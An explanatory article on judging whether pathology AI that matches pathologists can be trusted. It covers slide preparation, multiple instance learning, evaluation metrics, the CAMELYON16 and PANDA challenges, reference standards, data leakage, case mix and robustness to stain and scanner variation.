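# Judging whether diagnostic networks that match pathologists can be trusted

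## How a network reads a tissue slide, and what trusting it would mean

Pathologists are doctors who diagnose disease from tissue and cells, mostly by looking at thin stained slices under a microscope. Scanners that turn these slides into digital images came into use in the early 2000s, and US regulators approved the first scanning system for primary diagnosis in 2017 (Wang and Odabachian, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*). Computers can process these images using deep networks, which are programs with many layers of numerical weights that developers set by training on examples. On some tasks, these networks now agree with pathologists about as well as pathologists agree with each other. A hospital deciding whether to rely on such a network needs to know what goes into it, because much of that has nothing to do with disease.

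### From the needle to the scanner

A urologist who suspects prostate cancer uses a needle to take thin cylinders of tissue, called cores. A typical case has 12 to 18 of them, according to *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*. A technician soaks the cores in formalin, which stops decay and fixes the tissue's structure, then embeds them in paraffin wax. The technician cuts slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, lays them on glass and stains them, because unstained tissue is almost transparent. Haematoxylin turns the cell nuclei blue-purple and eosin turns most of the rest pink. Together they are the routine stain, known as H&E. A scanner then photographs the slide in thousands of small fields at 20× or 40× magnification, and software stitches them into one whole-slide image, which at 20× takes up one or two gigabytes.

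Each of these steps varies between laboratories. *The accuracy–utility gap* (Battiato, Montoya Silva and colleagues, 2026) groups the variations by the stage at which they arise. Fixation time, section thickness and staining change the tissue before it is scanned. The scanner's optics, colour calibration and file compression then change the image.

Section thickness, a technical choice that looks harmless, can change how nuclei appear on a slide. Laboratories cut sections between 2 and 5 micrometres thick. Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, had one technician cut 16 samples of normal-looking thyroid tissue at eight thicknesses each, from 0.5 to 10 micrometres, using the same microtome, staining batch and scanner. Across some 94 million nuclei, those in thicker sections were darker, and nuclei also measured larger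 as thickness rose to 4 micrometres. The difference in darkness between the common 3-micrometre cut and cuts at either 2 or 5 micrometres was statistically significant. Large, dark nuclei are among the signs pathologists use to recognise cancer. Shah and colleagues call thickness a potential confounding variable, but they ran no diagnostic network on these slides, so how much thickness would change a prediction is unknown.

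Stain also varies within and between laboratories, as *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology* notes. The scanner may matter more. In a set of sarcoma slides, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found that the colours of image tiles clustered largely by scanner rather than by the institution that did the staining. Pathologists can mostly read slides despite this variation. *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images* compares three scanners on slides with a different stain and describes differences in colour, density and noise that generally do not interfere with a pathologist's reading. A network tolerates such differences only if it learned to do so in training. This is one reason Silberman, Parwani and colleagues (2026), in a *Recommendation Statement* for the Digital Pathology Association, want laboratories to validate the scanning process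 and the algorithm separately.

### From tiles to a diagnosis

A whole-slide image is too large for a network to process at once, so software first discards the empty glass and cuts the rest into tiles. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (Ji, Zelic and colleagues, 2026) tests GleasonAI, a prostate-grading system whose tiles measure 256 by 256 pixels at one micrometre per pixel, or about a quarter of a millimetre across. *nnMIL* (2025), a framework for training slide-level models, uses tiles 512 pixels across at 20× magnification and 1,024 at 40×, so each tile covers the same area of tissue at either magnification.

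An encoder network turns each tile into an embedding, a list of numbers that later steps use in place of the image. GleasonAI's embeddings have 1,280 numbers, and those from the four encoders in *nnMIL* have between 1,024 and 2,560. Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers, and scanner colour can affect them as easily as gland structure can. The encoder usually processes each tile alone, so the embedding contains no information about the surrounding tissue. *TICON* (2025) aims to fix this limitation.

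The harder problem is the label. An archive holds a diagnosis for each core or slide and seldom any record of which tiles contain the cancer. Multiple instance learning is a way to train on such labels by treating the slide as a bag of tiles. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, start from the assumption that each tile $k$ has a hidden label $y_k$, 1 for cancer and 0 for none, and that the slide's label is

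$$Y = \max_k y_k.$$

One cancerous tile makes the slide positive, and a slide is negative only if every tile is. A network could copy this rule by scoring every tile and keeping the highest score, but it would then learn from little more than one tile per slide. Averaging has the opposite fault, since five cancerous tiles among a thousand make up half a percent of the average. Ilse and colleagues let a small additional network set the weights instead:

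$$z = \sum_k a_k h_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp\{w^\top \tanh(V h_k)\}}{\sum_j \exp\{w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\}}.$$

Here $h_k$ is the embedding of tile $k$, and $V$ and $w$ are learned during training. The term in the exponent scores the tile's relevance, and the division makes the weights $a_k$ add up to 1 however many tiles there are. The weighted average $z$ describes the whole slide, and a final layer converts it into a probability. GleasonAI uses a variant of this scheme. Its final layer gives probabilities for benign tissue and for Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5, which rank how disordered the glands look. The patterns translate into a grade group from 1 to 5.

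Training adjusts all these numbers until the network's predictions for whole slides match their labels, but the labels do not specify what in a slide should produce the match. If the cancerous slides happen to share some other property, the network can match the labels just as well from tiles showing that property as from tiles showing tumour. According to *Information-driven Fusion of Pathology Foundation Models for Enhanced Disease Characterization* (2025), networks of this type are particularly susceptible to this error because training has to search thousands of features across tens of thousands of tiles, few of which bear on the label.

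GleasonAI's developers trained its encoder and aggregator together for one task, on 61,483 whole-slide images from 4,467 patients. By contrast, developers of a pathology foundation model first pretrain a large encoder without diagnoses. They use self-supervised learning, in which the training task is derived from the images themselves. *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* (Zabihollahy, Mankaruos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting how far an image has been rotated. UNI, a widely used foundation model, learned from over 100 million images of 20 tissue types. To build a diagnostic model, developers then typically freeze the encoder and train only a small aggregator on labelled slides. Because encoders can be reused this way, *From Patches to Patients* (2026) could compare 19 of them on 42 slide-level tasks. Reuse also means that any information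 about stain or scanner captured by a shared encoder is available to every diagnostic model built on it.

Ji and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They gave UNI and another foundation model, Virchow2, the same type of aggregator and the same training slides as GleasonAI. All three performed comparably on recent biopsies. On older ones, going back to 1998, agreement with the pathologist declined for both foundation models but held steady for GleasonAI. The comparison was exploratory and used only Swedish slides, and GleasonAI's lead developer co-wrote the paper, so the result is weak evidence for preferring single-task training in general.

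### The usual measures

In the smaller of the two test sets in Ji and colleagues' study, the reference pathologist called 913 cores malignant and 1,180 benign. GleasonAI's results on this set illustrate each standard measure.

| Measure | What it gives | GleasonAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of malignant cases that the model flags | 885 of 913 (96.9%) |
| Specificity | Share of benign cases that the model clears | 1,100 of 1,180 (93.2%) |
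| AUROC | Probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.990, so the malignant core ranks higher in 99 of 100 random pairs |
| Weighted kappa | Agreement on grade, corrected for chance and weighted by the size of the disagreement | 0.86 |

Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a case counts as positive. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. AUROC doesn't depend on a chosen cut-off, so it is convenient for comparing models, but it doesn't show how well a model performs at the cut-off a hospital will use.

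Kappa needs a little arithmetic. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

If two raters each call 90% of cores benign, they would agree on 82% of cores by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. For grades, Ji and colleagues weight each disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing grade 1 with grade 4 counts nine times as much as confusing it with grade 2. Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. When Ji and colleagues left out the benign cores, on which agreement is easier, weighted kappa fell from 0.86 to 0.71.

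All four measures compare the model's predictions with a reference standard, the diagnosis that the evaluators treat as correct. None of them shows what in the image the model based those predictions on.

### Confounders, shortcuts and distribution shift

A developer might collect slides from two hospitals. One is a cancer centre where most biopsies are malignant, and its laboratory cuts thick sections that come out dark. The other sees mostly benign biopsies and produces paler slides. The hospital is then a *confounder*, a variable associated with both the image and the label. Darkness can become a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the available data without being a sign of the condition. A network that calls dark slides malignant will do well on new slides from the same two hospitals. At a third hospital, which cuts thick sections of mostly healthy tissue, it will raise many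 false alarms because of a *distribution shift*, a systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

The three often occur together, but they don't have to. A network that relies on gland borders and uses no shortcut can still fail on thick, blurry sections. And a shortcut can keep working at a new hospital if dark slides and cancer happen to be correlated there too.

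### What a claim of trust contains

To be testable, a claim that a model is trustworthy has to name a model version, a task, a patient population, a role and a tolerable error rate. AccessGUDID's *DEVICE* (2021), the US medical device register's entry for the commercial cancer detector Paige Prostate, specifies three of these. The version is 1.X, and the task is to find spots suspicious for cancer in H&E-stained prostate needle biopsies. The software's role begins after the pathologist's first review, when it marks the single most suspicious location. A hospital has to specify its own patient population and the error rate it can accept.

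How a network is run matters even when the network itself stays the same. GleasonAI consists of ten networks that vote, and its original procedure took three predictions from each. Ji and colleagues took one from each to save computation, so their results strictly apply to the shorter procedure. Their study population was also narrower than it might appear, because the slides came from a cancer register and even the benign cores were from men with prostate cancer. A clinic where many men turn out not to have prostate cancer would need its own test. ADLM, the laboratory-medicine association that publishes *Lab Advocate*, recommends validating any clinical AI in the local patient population.

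The evidence needed to trust a network depends most on its role. If, for example, a hospital uses Paige Prostate only to sort the queue so that suspicious cases come up early, a pathologist still reads every case, but a cancer the software misses waits longer. The hospital therefore needs to know how well the software ranks cases and how long the lowest-ranked cancers would wait.

As a second reader, the software checks a pathologist who has already formed an opinion. It is useful in this role if the pathologist does better with it than without it, since a cancer that the software misses does no harm if the pathologist has found it and stands by the finding. The US regulator, the FDA, authorised the product for this role based on a study in which 16 pathologists read 527 slides with and without assistance. Assistance improved cancer detection on individual slides by 7.3% on average, but the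 study did not measure the effect on patients' final diagnoses. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring that effect in English hospitals. In one phase, pathologists recorded a diagnosis before they saw the software's output. After seeing it, they changed their diagnosis in 21 of 386 cases, and five of those changes could have affected treatment.

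The same phase of the same study gives much less support for using the software as sole reader, even if only for the cases it marks as clear. The negative predictive value, the share of the software's negative calls that were correct, was between 76.7% and 83.3%. In roughly one in five cleared cases, 11 in all, the final report named something suspicious. Nine of the 11 were atypical small acinar proliferation, a poorly defined category for small groups of glands that look suspicious but fall short of a cancer diagnosis. The percentage is unstable because the phase included few benign cases. It could also miss some errors, since pathologists wrote the final reports after seeing the software's output, and a cancer that both overlooked would not be counted. The 11 errors were mostly harmless because a pathologist read the cases first, but with the software as sole reader, all 11 would have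 been reported as benign.

Evidence for using a network as the sole reader would therefore have to come from consecutive, unselected patients, include many cancers, and use a reference standard set independently of the software. The prostate tool in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* flagged all 109 malignant slides in its external test. When a test of $n$ independent cases produces no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence), which here is just under 3%. To show a miss rate below one in a thousand, a developer would need to test about 3,000 malignant slides with no misses.

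Hospitals have a reason to gradually move towards letting software report some cases by itself, which is the more demanding role. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway*, a study of prostate MRI, points out that this reduces radiologists' workload, whereas a second opinion from software leaves them with just as many cases to read. The same holds for pathologists, but the second-reader studies would not cover this use.

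The tests that a hospital can run or ask for address three questions. Does the model work on new cases, from patients and laboratories that supplied no training data? Does it rely on signs of the disease rather than a shortcut? Would another equally good model give the same answer? A model can work on new cases and still rely on a shortcut, because the new laboratories may share the association that the shortcut exploits. The third question matters because if separately trained models score equally well but disagree about a patient, the diagnosis depends on which model the hospital bought. GleasonAI reports the majority verdict of its ten networks, so a core on which they split six to four receives a grade in the same way as a core on which all ten agree.

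## What a result that matches pathologists shows

Most claims that software reads slides as well as pathologists come from studies in which researchers have a model and some pathologists read slides with known diagnoses, then score both against those diagnoses. These studies follow the pattern set by two competitions, one on lymph nodes and one on prostate biopsies.

### CAMELYON16 and PANDA

*Weakly supervised artificial intelligence for multi-cancer detection of lymph node metastasis* calls the CAMELYON16 competition, whose results came out in 2017, a milestone. The competing algorithms had to decide whether a lymph node from a woman with breast cancer contained metastases, deposits of tumour that had spread from the breast. The organisers collected 399 slides, one per patient, from two Dutch hospitals and kept 129 for the test, 49 with metastases and 80 without. Twenty-three teams submitted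 32 algorithms. The best had an AUROC of 0.994, while 11 pathologists who read the same slides averaged 0.810.

Those pathologists had about two hours for all 129 slides, or just under a minute per slide, though the limit was flexible and the slowest took three hours. Another pathologist, who had no time limit, spent about 30 hours and scored 0.966, close to the 0.960 average of the five best algorithms. The best algorithms therefore did better than pathologists who were short of time and roughly matched one who had far more time than a hospital could offer.

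*Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) describes the PANDA challenge, which was larger and stricter. Its 1,010 teams used 10,616 biopsies from the Netherlands and Sweden to train algorithms to assign grade groups. The organisers then reran 15 teams' algorithms without the developers' involvement and tested them on biopsies the developers had never seen. Average weighted kappa with uropathologists, who specialise in organs such as the prostate, was 0.931 on biopsies from the training hospitals. On biopsies prepared by other laboratories, it was 0.862 for the American set and 0.868 for the Swedish set.

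Twenty general pathologists from the US graded 237 of the American cases. Their average kappa was 0.820 and the algorithms' was 0.828, a difference well within chance. But the two groups made different mistakes. The algorithms missed 1.9% of cancers on average, and the pathologists missed 7.3%. Among benign biopsies, a representative algorithm correctly cleared 75% and a representative pathologist 95%. That algorithm might suit the role of a second reader who checks for missed cancers, but as the sole reader it would report cancer in a quarter of benign biopsies. Moving the cut-off would reduce these false alarms but miss more cancers, and a hospital can't tell from the matching kappas that there is anything to adjust.

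### Performance in 2025 and 2026

Specialised networks remain strongest on narrow tasks. Bani (2026) reviews the field in *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* and finds consistent gains from software that helps pathologists find small tumour deposits in lymph nodes, count dividing cells or spot *Helicobacter* bacteria in stomach biopsies. Most of the evidence is retrospective, meaning researchers ran the software on archived slides, and only a minority of products on the market have peer-reviewed external validation. Lymph-node models now cover many cancers instead of one. Wang, Chen and colleagues introduced one such model, UPATHLN, in *High-sensitivity pan-cancer AI assessment of lymph node metastasis via uncertainty quantification* (2026). Zuraw gives its sensitivity as 100% in an episode of the *Digital Pathology Podcast*.

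The evidence is further along for some diseases than for others. In *Artificial intelligence and triple negative breast cancer*, Faa, Lai and colleagues (2026) use a six-level scale that is useful for placing any study. E1 is a small feasibility study with no independent test set. E4 is a fixed model tested on an independent cohort, E5 is a prospective study, and E6 is proof that using the tool improves patient outcomes, or maintains them with less burden. PANDA would be E4. For triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive subtype, Faa and colleagues found mostly small or single-centre retrospective studies, and no tool whose clinical utility had been shown in a prospective trial.

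General vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, are newer candidates. In *DALPHIN*, Lems, Moonemans and colleagues (2026) gave 300 cases covering 130 diagnoses to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and PathChat+, a model built for pathology, and compared the answers with those of 31 pathologists. The difference from subspecialty experts was not statistically significant on four of six tasks for PathChat+, two for Gemini and one for GPT-5. Asked whether tumours were benign or malignant, GPT-5 called 33.5% of the malignant ones benign, and Gemini called 19.6% of the benign ones malignant.

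"No significant difference" is a weaker finding than "equal". Only 78 cases had expert answers to that question about tumour behaviour. If experts got 90% of 78 cases right and a model got 80%, a standard comparison of two proportions would give a p-value of about 0.08, so the ten-point gap would not count as significant. To show that a model is as good as an expert, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a shortfall they would tolerate, then collect enough cases to rule out a larger one.

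Newer general models do better, though on easier material. *CaseScope* (2026), a benchmark from November, presents several selected views of one lesion, and proprietary models scored between 83.2% and 93.2% on it. For a weaker group of models, whose best score was 81.5%, the images added a median of only 3.4 points. These models could get most of their score from the text alone, so any benchmark of this type needs a comparison run without images.

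In both benchmarks, someone had already chosen which parts of the tissue to show. According to *PathAgentBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), most pathology benchmarks work this way, so they leave largely untested whether a model can find the evidence on a whole slide. That search is a large part of a pathologist's work.

For *Pathology-CoT* (2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues recorded how eight pathologists moved and zoomed across 137 lymph-node slides from patients with bowel cancer. They trained a small detector to propose regions those pathologists would have inspected, and passed the regions to a general vision-language model. The combined system, Pathology-o3, flagged every positive slide in a test set from Stanford, where OpenAI's o3 model flagged 87.5%. On 321 slides from Sweden, it flagged 97.6% of the positive ones. The study has since appeared in *Nature*. Exame's *IA aprende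 a 'pensar' como médicos e melhora busca por câncer* (2026) explains that the study aimed to improve general models, not to beat specialised cancer detectors. Wang and colleagues did not compare Pathology-o3 with networks based on multiple instance learning, so a hospital can't tell from the study whether it is better than the software already on sale.

It is hard to establish how many false alarms Pathology-o3 raises, because the figures in the preprint conflict. For the Stanford slides, the preprint reports 100% recall (also called sensitivity), 84.5% precision (the share of flagged slides that are positive) and 75.4% accuracy (the share of all slides classified correctly). With 100% recall, the system's only errors were false alarms. These made up 15.5% of the flagged slides, so they can't exceed 15.5% of all slides, and accuracy should be at least 84.5%. The figures for the Swedish slides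 also conflict. Pathology-o3's three measures imply that about half the slides were positive, while those for OpenAI's o3 on the same slides imply about one in eight. At least one of the reported figures must measure something else. Readers can do this kind of check in a few minutes with a calculator for any paper that reports three related measures.

### Who set the reference standard

The reference standard determines what counts as an error, so it is the first thing to look up. In CAMELYON16, pathologists checked every marked metastasis. For difficult slides and those that looked negative, the organisers added immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to stain a protein found in tumour cells but not in lymph-node cells. This made the standard partly independent of how pathologists read H&E-stained slides, so it could reveal their mistakes. Even a pathologist with unlimited time missed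 27.6% of the individual metastases, though only about 6% of the positive slides.

A Gleason grade is a judgement about how glands look, so no stain can confirm it. PANDA's organisers relied on uropathologists instead. Two graded each biopsy in the American test set, and a third reviewed those on which they disagreed. A single uropathologist graded the external Swedish set and had also graded the Swedish part of the training data.

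This matters because a model can learn one person's habits. Suppose a pathologist misgrades 10% of biopsies in a consistent way. A perfect model scored against that pathologist would get 90%, and a model that had learned the same habit could score higher. Bulten and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but the effect was probably small in their study, since the algorithms did almost as well (0.862 compared with 0.868) against the American panel, which had no part in the training labels.

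Some reference standards involve little new judgement by a pathologist. For the 800 *CaseScope* cases that come from published atlases, two language models each derived a diagnosis from the caption, and the developers kept it if the two agreed. This is reasonable when the caption names the disease, but it can't catch a mistake in the atlas.

Data cleaning can cause a related problem. Several PANDA teams dropped or relabelled training biopsies whose grades clashed with their model's predictions, because they suspected the pathologist had erred. This is legitimate for training data and may have helped, but doing the same to test data would hide the model's errors.

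### How far pathologists disagree

A kappa of 0.86 is hard to interpret without knowing how pathologists score on the same cases. On PANDA's American set, the uropathologists who set the standard agreed with each other at 0.907, while general pathologists agreed with that standard at 0.820 on their subset. The claim that the algorithms reached "pathologist level" is therefore true for general pathologists but doubtful for specialists. On 70 Dutch cases, the algorithms clearly did better than a group of 13 pathologists from eight countries, scoring 0.876 against 0.765. The pathologists' scores differed by more than 0.05 between the two panels, far more than the gap between algorithms and pathologists in the American comparison.

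For some diseases, pathologists agree so little that there is hardly a standard for a network to match. In *Rethinking Machine Learning Model Evaluation in Pathology*, Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022) show that pathologists agree poorly on the features of NASH, an aggressive form of fatty liver disease, and that agreement was little or no better in a 2020 study than in one from 2005. Pathologists also disagree with themselves when they see the same slide again later. Javed and colleagues advise developers to collect several readings of each image, including repeat readings by the same person after a gap, and to compare the model's agreement with the consensus to the pathologists' agreement with one another. They suggest that if the pathologists agree very little, the task may not be fit for machine learning at all.

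### Whether the human readers worked normally

A model can match pathologists because it is good or because the study made the pathologists perform worse than usual. CAMELYON16's two-hour time limit is the obvious example of the second. The organisers chose it after asking four pathologists what would be realistic, but they warned that it doesn't represent the pace of work everywhere.

The lack of their usual tools probably affected the readers as much as the time limit did. They had one H&E slide per patient. In ordinary practice they would have had sections from several depths of the node, and Dutch rules required immunohistochemistry, which helps reveal small deposits, on any node that looked negative. The readers found 92.9% of the slides with a macrometastasis, a deposit at least 2 millimetres across, but only 38.3% of those with nothing larger than a micrometastasis, between 0.2 and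 2 millimetres. Because the 38.3% describes what pathologists see in a minute on one slide, it shouldn't be taken as the share of micrometastases that Dutch hospitals find.

The choice of measure also favoured the algorithms. AUROC depends only on how the slides are ranked, which suits a network's continuous score. The pathologists gave each slide one of five ratings, from definitely normal to definitely tumour. For yes-or-no answers, AUROC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. The panel's sensitivity was 62.8% and its specificity 98.5%, which average to 0.807, so the finer ratings added almost nothing to its AUROC of 0.810. This explains part of the gap in AUROC, but the best algorithm still found more of the positive slides than each of the 11 pathologists when its cut-off was set to match that pathologist's specificity.

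PANDA's general pathologists had no set time limit that would explain their errors, but they too worked outside the clinic and without clinical information. They graded single biopsies, whereas in practice a pathologist looks at all of a patient's cores together. In Lems and colleagues' study, both models and pathologists saw regions that another pathologist had selected, usually with the organ named but without a standard clinical history. A fair comparison like this puts both under the same conditions, but it doesn't show how either would do under hospital conditions, or how a pathologist would do with the software's help, which takes a different kind of trial to measure.

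### Whether the data were split by patient

Developers divide their slides into a training set and a test set, and all of a patient's slides have to go in the same set. PANDA's development set had 10,616 biopsies from 2,113 patients, about five each. If the organisers had divided it by biopsy, most patients would have had tissue in both sets. Two cores from one man often contain the same tumour and usually went through the same staining batch. A network that had memorised the first core could recognise the second and give it the same label without having learned anything about grading. This is called data leakage, and it raises the test score but can't be detected from the score alone. The organisers avoided it by keeping each patient's samples in one set. CAMELYON16 had one slide per patient, so the problem couldn't arise.

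Information can also leak through repeated testing. PANDA's teams submitted 34,262 versions of their algorithms and received a score for each. With that many versions, some will score well by luck, so a team's highest score will partly reflect luck. The organisers therefore showed teams only their scores on a tuning set of 393 biopsies. They ran every version on a second set of 545 biopsies at the same time, but withheld those results until the competition closed.

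With vision-language models, test data may leak through the pretraining data, which developers gather from the internet and seldom publish. If a benchmark's images and answers are online, a model may have seen them. Lems and colleagues describe PathVQA, an earlier set of pathology questions, as fully exposed in this way. They published their own images and questions but kept the answers on a server that scores submissions. This is about as much protection as is possible when a commercial model can't be run where the data is held, though it wouldn't help if a case had already appeared in print.

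### Whether the case mix resembles practice

Test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic sees, because researchers need enough positive cases to measure sensitivity. A positive result is therefore less likely to be correct in the clinic than in the test set. If a model with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.95 is run on 2,000 cases, half of them diseased, it will produce on average 950 true positives and 50 false positives, so 95% of its positive results will be correct. If only 20 of the 2,000 cases are diseased, it will produce on average 19 true positives and 99 false positives, so only about 16% will be correct.

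| | Half the cases are cancer | One in twenty is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Benign cases | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Cancers flagged (95%) | 950 | 95 |
| Benign cases flagged (5%) | 50 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 95% | 50% |

The model is the same in both columns. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of cases with cancer, the share of positive calls that are right is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)},$$

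where PPV stands for positive predictive value. PANDA's American set was 66% cancer. With the representative algorithm's sensitivity of 98.6% and specificity of 75.2%, about 88% of its positive calls there were right. In a clinic where 30% of biopsies contained cancer, the same two rates would give 63%. A hospital can put its own figure into the formula before it buys anything. Javed and colleagues recommend a related measure for software that sorts cases: fix the share of cancers it has to catch, then report how many of its flags are right at that setting.

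The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across places, which is true only if the cases are equally hard. CAMELYON16 deliberately used a much harder mix than usual, in which 27 of the 49 positive slides had nothing larger than a micrometastasis. If that proportion had been one in five, equally skilled readers would have had a sensitivity of 82% instead of 63%. The mix of benign cases matters too. PANDA's organisers kept difficult ones, such as inflamed tissue and benign glands that mimic cancer, but did not test separately how the algorithms handled them.

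### How many cases are enough

A model can score perfectly on a small test and still miss cancers in practice. A model that misses 3% of cancers has a $0.97^{100}$, or about 4.8%, chance of catching all of the cancers in a test of 100. Zero misses in 100 therefore makes a true miss rate of about 3% only just implausible by the usual 5% criterion, and lower rates remain possible. A model that misses 1% of cancers would pass this test more than a third of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for the miss rate $p$ gives the $3/n$ rule, $p \approx 3/n$.

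How much UPATHLN's 100% sensitivity and Pathology-o3's 100% recall show depends on how many positive cases each was tested on. Wang and colleagues give a confidence interval for every other recall in their comparison but not for their own 100%. They computed the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the test results and seeing how much the score varies. If the results contain no misses, every sample gives 100%, and the score looks certain however few cases were tested. The $3/n$ rule avoids this problem, but it requires independent cases, and 100 positive slides from 20 patients count as fewer than 100 independent cases.

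### How an average hides a failure

Hidden stratification occurs when a model does badly on a subgroup while its overall score stays high. For example, a test set of 1,000 cancers might contain 950 of a common type and 50 of a rare one. Model A finds 98% of the common type and 40% of the rare type, 951 cancers in all. Model B finds 95% of each, or 950. Their overall sensitivities are 95.1% and 95.0%, so a buyer comparing them on that measure would have no reason to prefer either. But Model A would miss the cancer in 60% of patients with the rare type, compared with 5% for Model B.

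Real results differ this much between subgroups. When Lems and colleagues asked the three vision-language models which organ a sample came from, average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.90 for skin and from 0.33 to 0.43 for soft tissue. The CAMELYON16 readers' sensitivity of 62.8% was likewise an average of 92.9% for large metastases and 38.3% for small ones. We know about both differences because the researchers recorded the subgroups and reported them separately. If nobody has recorded a subgroup, such as an unusual growth pattern filed under the common diagnosis, no table can show its results separately.

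Javed and colleagues advise developers to add rare and borderline cases to the test set and report results for each group. The added cases distort the overall average, so developers then need to reweight it to the proportions seen in practice. The cases are still worth adding because an ordinary test set contains too few. If a rare type makes up 5% of cancers, a test set with 100 cancers will include about five of that type, and a model that finds all five could still be missing as many as 45% of such cancers.

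## Testing on hospitals, scanners and stains the model has not seen

A test set from the hospitals that supplied the training slides can't show how a model handles another laboratory's stain or scanner. In *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts*, Gustafsson and Rantalainen (2024) used the public PANDA slides to train small grading models on the output of frozen encoders. With UNI as the encoder, weighted kappa was 0.888 when both training and test slides came from a mix of the Dutch and Swedish hospitals, but 0.247 when they trained on the Dutch slides alone and tested on the Swedish ones.

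Researchers have four main ways to measure how much performance a model loses on unfamiliar slides. They can alter images digitally, have several laboratories stain or scan the same tissue, leave one hospital's slides out of training and test on those, or test a finished model at new hospitals. Methods later in this list come closer to real use but make it harder to see what caused a failure.

### Simulated changes to the image

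Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, change only the stain. Their method relies on the fact that a dye absorbs more light the more of it there is. If $I$ is a pixel's brightness and $I_0$ that of clear glass, the pixel's optical density is $-\log(I/I_0)$, calculated separately for red, green and blue. It is roughly a sum of contributions from the two dyes:

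$$\text{OD} \approx i_H s_H + i_E s_E + i_R s_R.$$

Here $s_H$ and $s_E$ are the colours of haematoxylin and eosin on that slide, $i_H$ and $i_E$ are the amounts of each dye in the pixel, and the last term is whatever the two dyes don't explain. In the protocol, the tester picks target stains from a library that covers 11 staining conditions on seven scanners, then estimates the colours and amounts on each test slide. The tester then rebuilds the slide with the target values, keeping the shapes of the nuclei and glands, and runs the model on it.

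Schoenpflug and colleagues tested how staining affects 306 models that predict microsatellite instability, a DNA-repair defect that affects treatment, from bowel-cancer slides of 738 patients. On the original slides, AUROC ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. They then rebuilt every slide with weak stain, strong stain, two dyes of similar colour and two dyes of distinct colour. The gap between a model's best and worst AUROC ranged from 0.007 to 0.079 and correlated only weakly with the model's performance (−0.28), so a buyer can't infer stability from a high score. The most accurate model, at 0.911, had a gap of 0.021, while several models built on the UNI2-h encoder scored almost as well with gaps of 0.009 to 0.013. Changing the stain wasn't always harmful, since 127 of the 306 models did best on the strongly stained version.

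The method leaves out everything that happens to tissue before staining, such as fixation and section thickness, as well as folds, poor focus and file compression.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) covers more kinds of change, applying eleven, including noise, compression, stain colour, blur and rotation, to tiles from four datasets. It compares twelve pathology foundation models with two older networks. For each kind of change, the researchers' software searched for the version that did the most damage within a set limit. They raised the limit in steps and averaged the AUROC over all of them. The averages were about 0.8 to 1.0 for blur, rotation, cropping and zoom, 0.6 to 0.75 for stain and colour, and 0.4 to 0.6 for noise, brightness and compression. Noise from a real scanner isn't selected to do the most damage to each tile, so these figures are more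 useful for comparing models than for predicting performance at a hospital.

Robustness increased with model size up to roughly 300 to 600 million parameters (the adjustable weights in a network), then levelled off. Models with over a billion parameters did no better and sometimes worse. The models' developers also used different slides and training methods, so the comparison can't show what a larger version of the same model would do. But Gustafsson and Rantalainen also found that newer encoders pretrained on at least twice as many slides improved only slightly and inconsistently on their predecessors when moved from the Dutch hospital to the Swedish one.

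### The same tissue, stained or scanned again

Researchers can also use real laboratories instead of a simulation. For *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, researchers cut one tumour of each of 14 types into neighbouring sections and sent one section of each tumour to each of 30 British hospital laboratories for routine staining. They scanned the returned slides on three scanners, which gave 1,243 images. Neighbouring sections contain nearly the same tissue, so most of the difference between two images of one tumour comes from the stain or the scanner. The design can't test the effects of fixation and cutting, which were done before the sections were sent out. It also includes only 14 patients, too few to show how well a model diagnoses any of the tumours.

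The same team tested the effect of scanners separately. They scanned eight cases of each diagnosis, all stained in one laboratory, on all three scanners. They trained one classifier on each scanner's images and tested all three classifiers on slides from an Aperio scanner. Classifiers built on the foundation models UNI-v2 and TITAN stayed accurate whichever scanner the training images came from. Those built on CONCH-v1.5, Virchow and PRISM did noticeably worse when the training images came from a different scanner.

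Rescanning also needs no reference standard, because researchers can compare a model's answers on one scan with its answers on another. Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, scanned 339 prostate slides from Iraq on three machines, one of them cheap and compact. For each of three grading models, the grades it gave to scans from any two machines agreed with a weighted kappa above 0.90. A model that made the same mistake on every scan would also do well on this test.

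### Leaving out a hospital or a scanner

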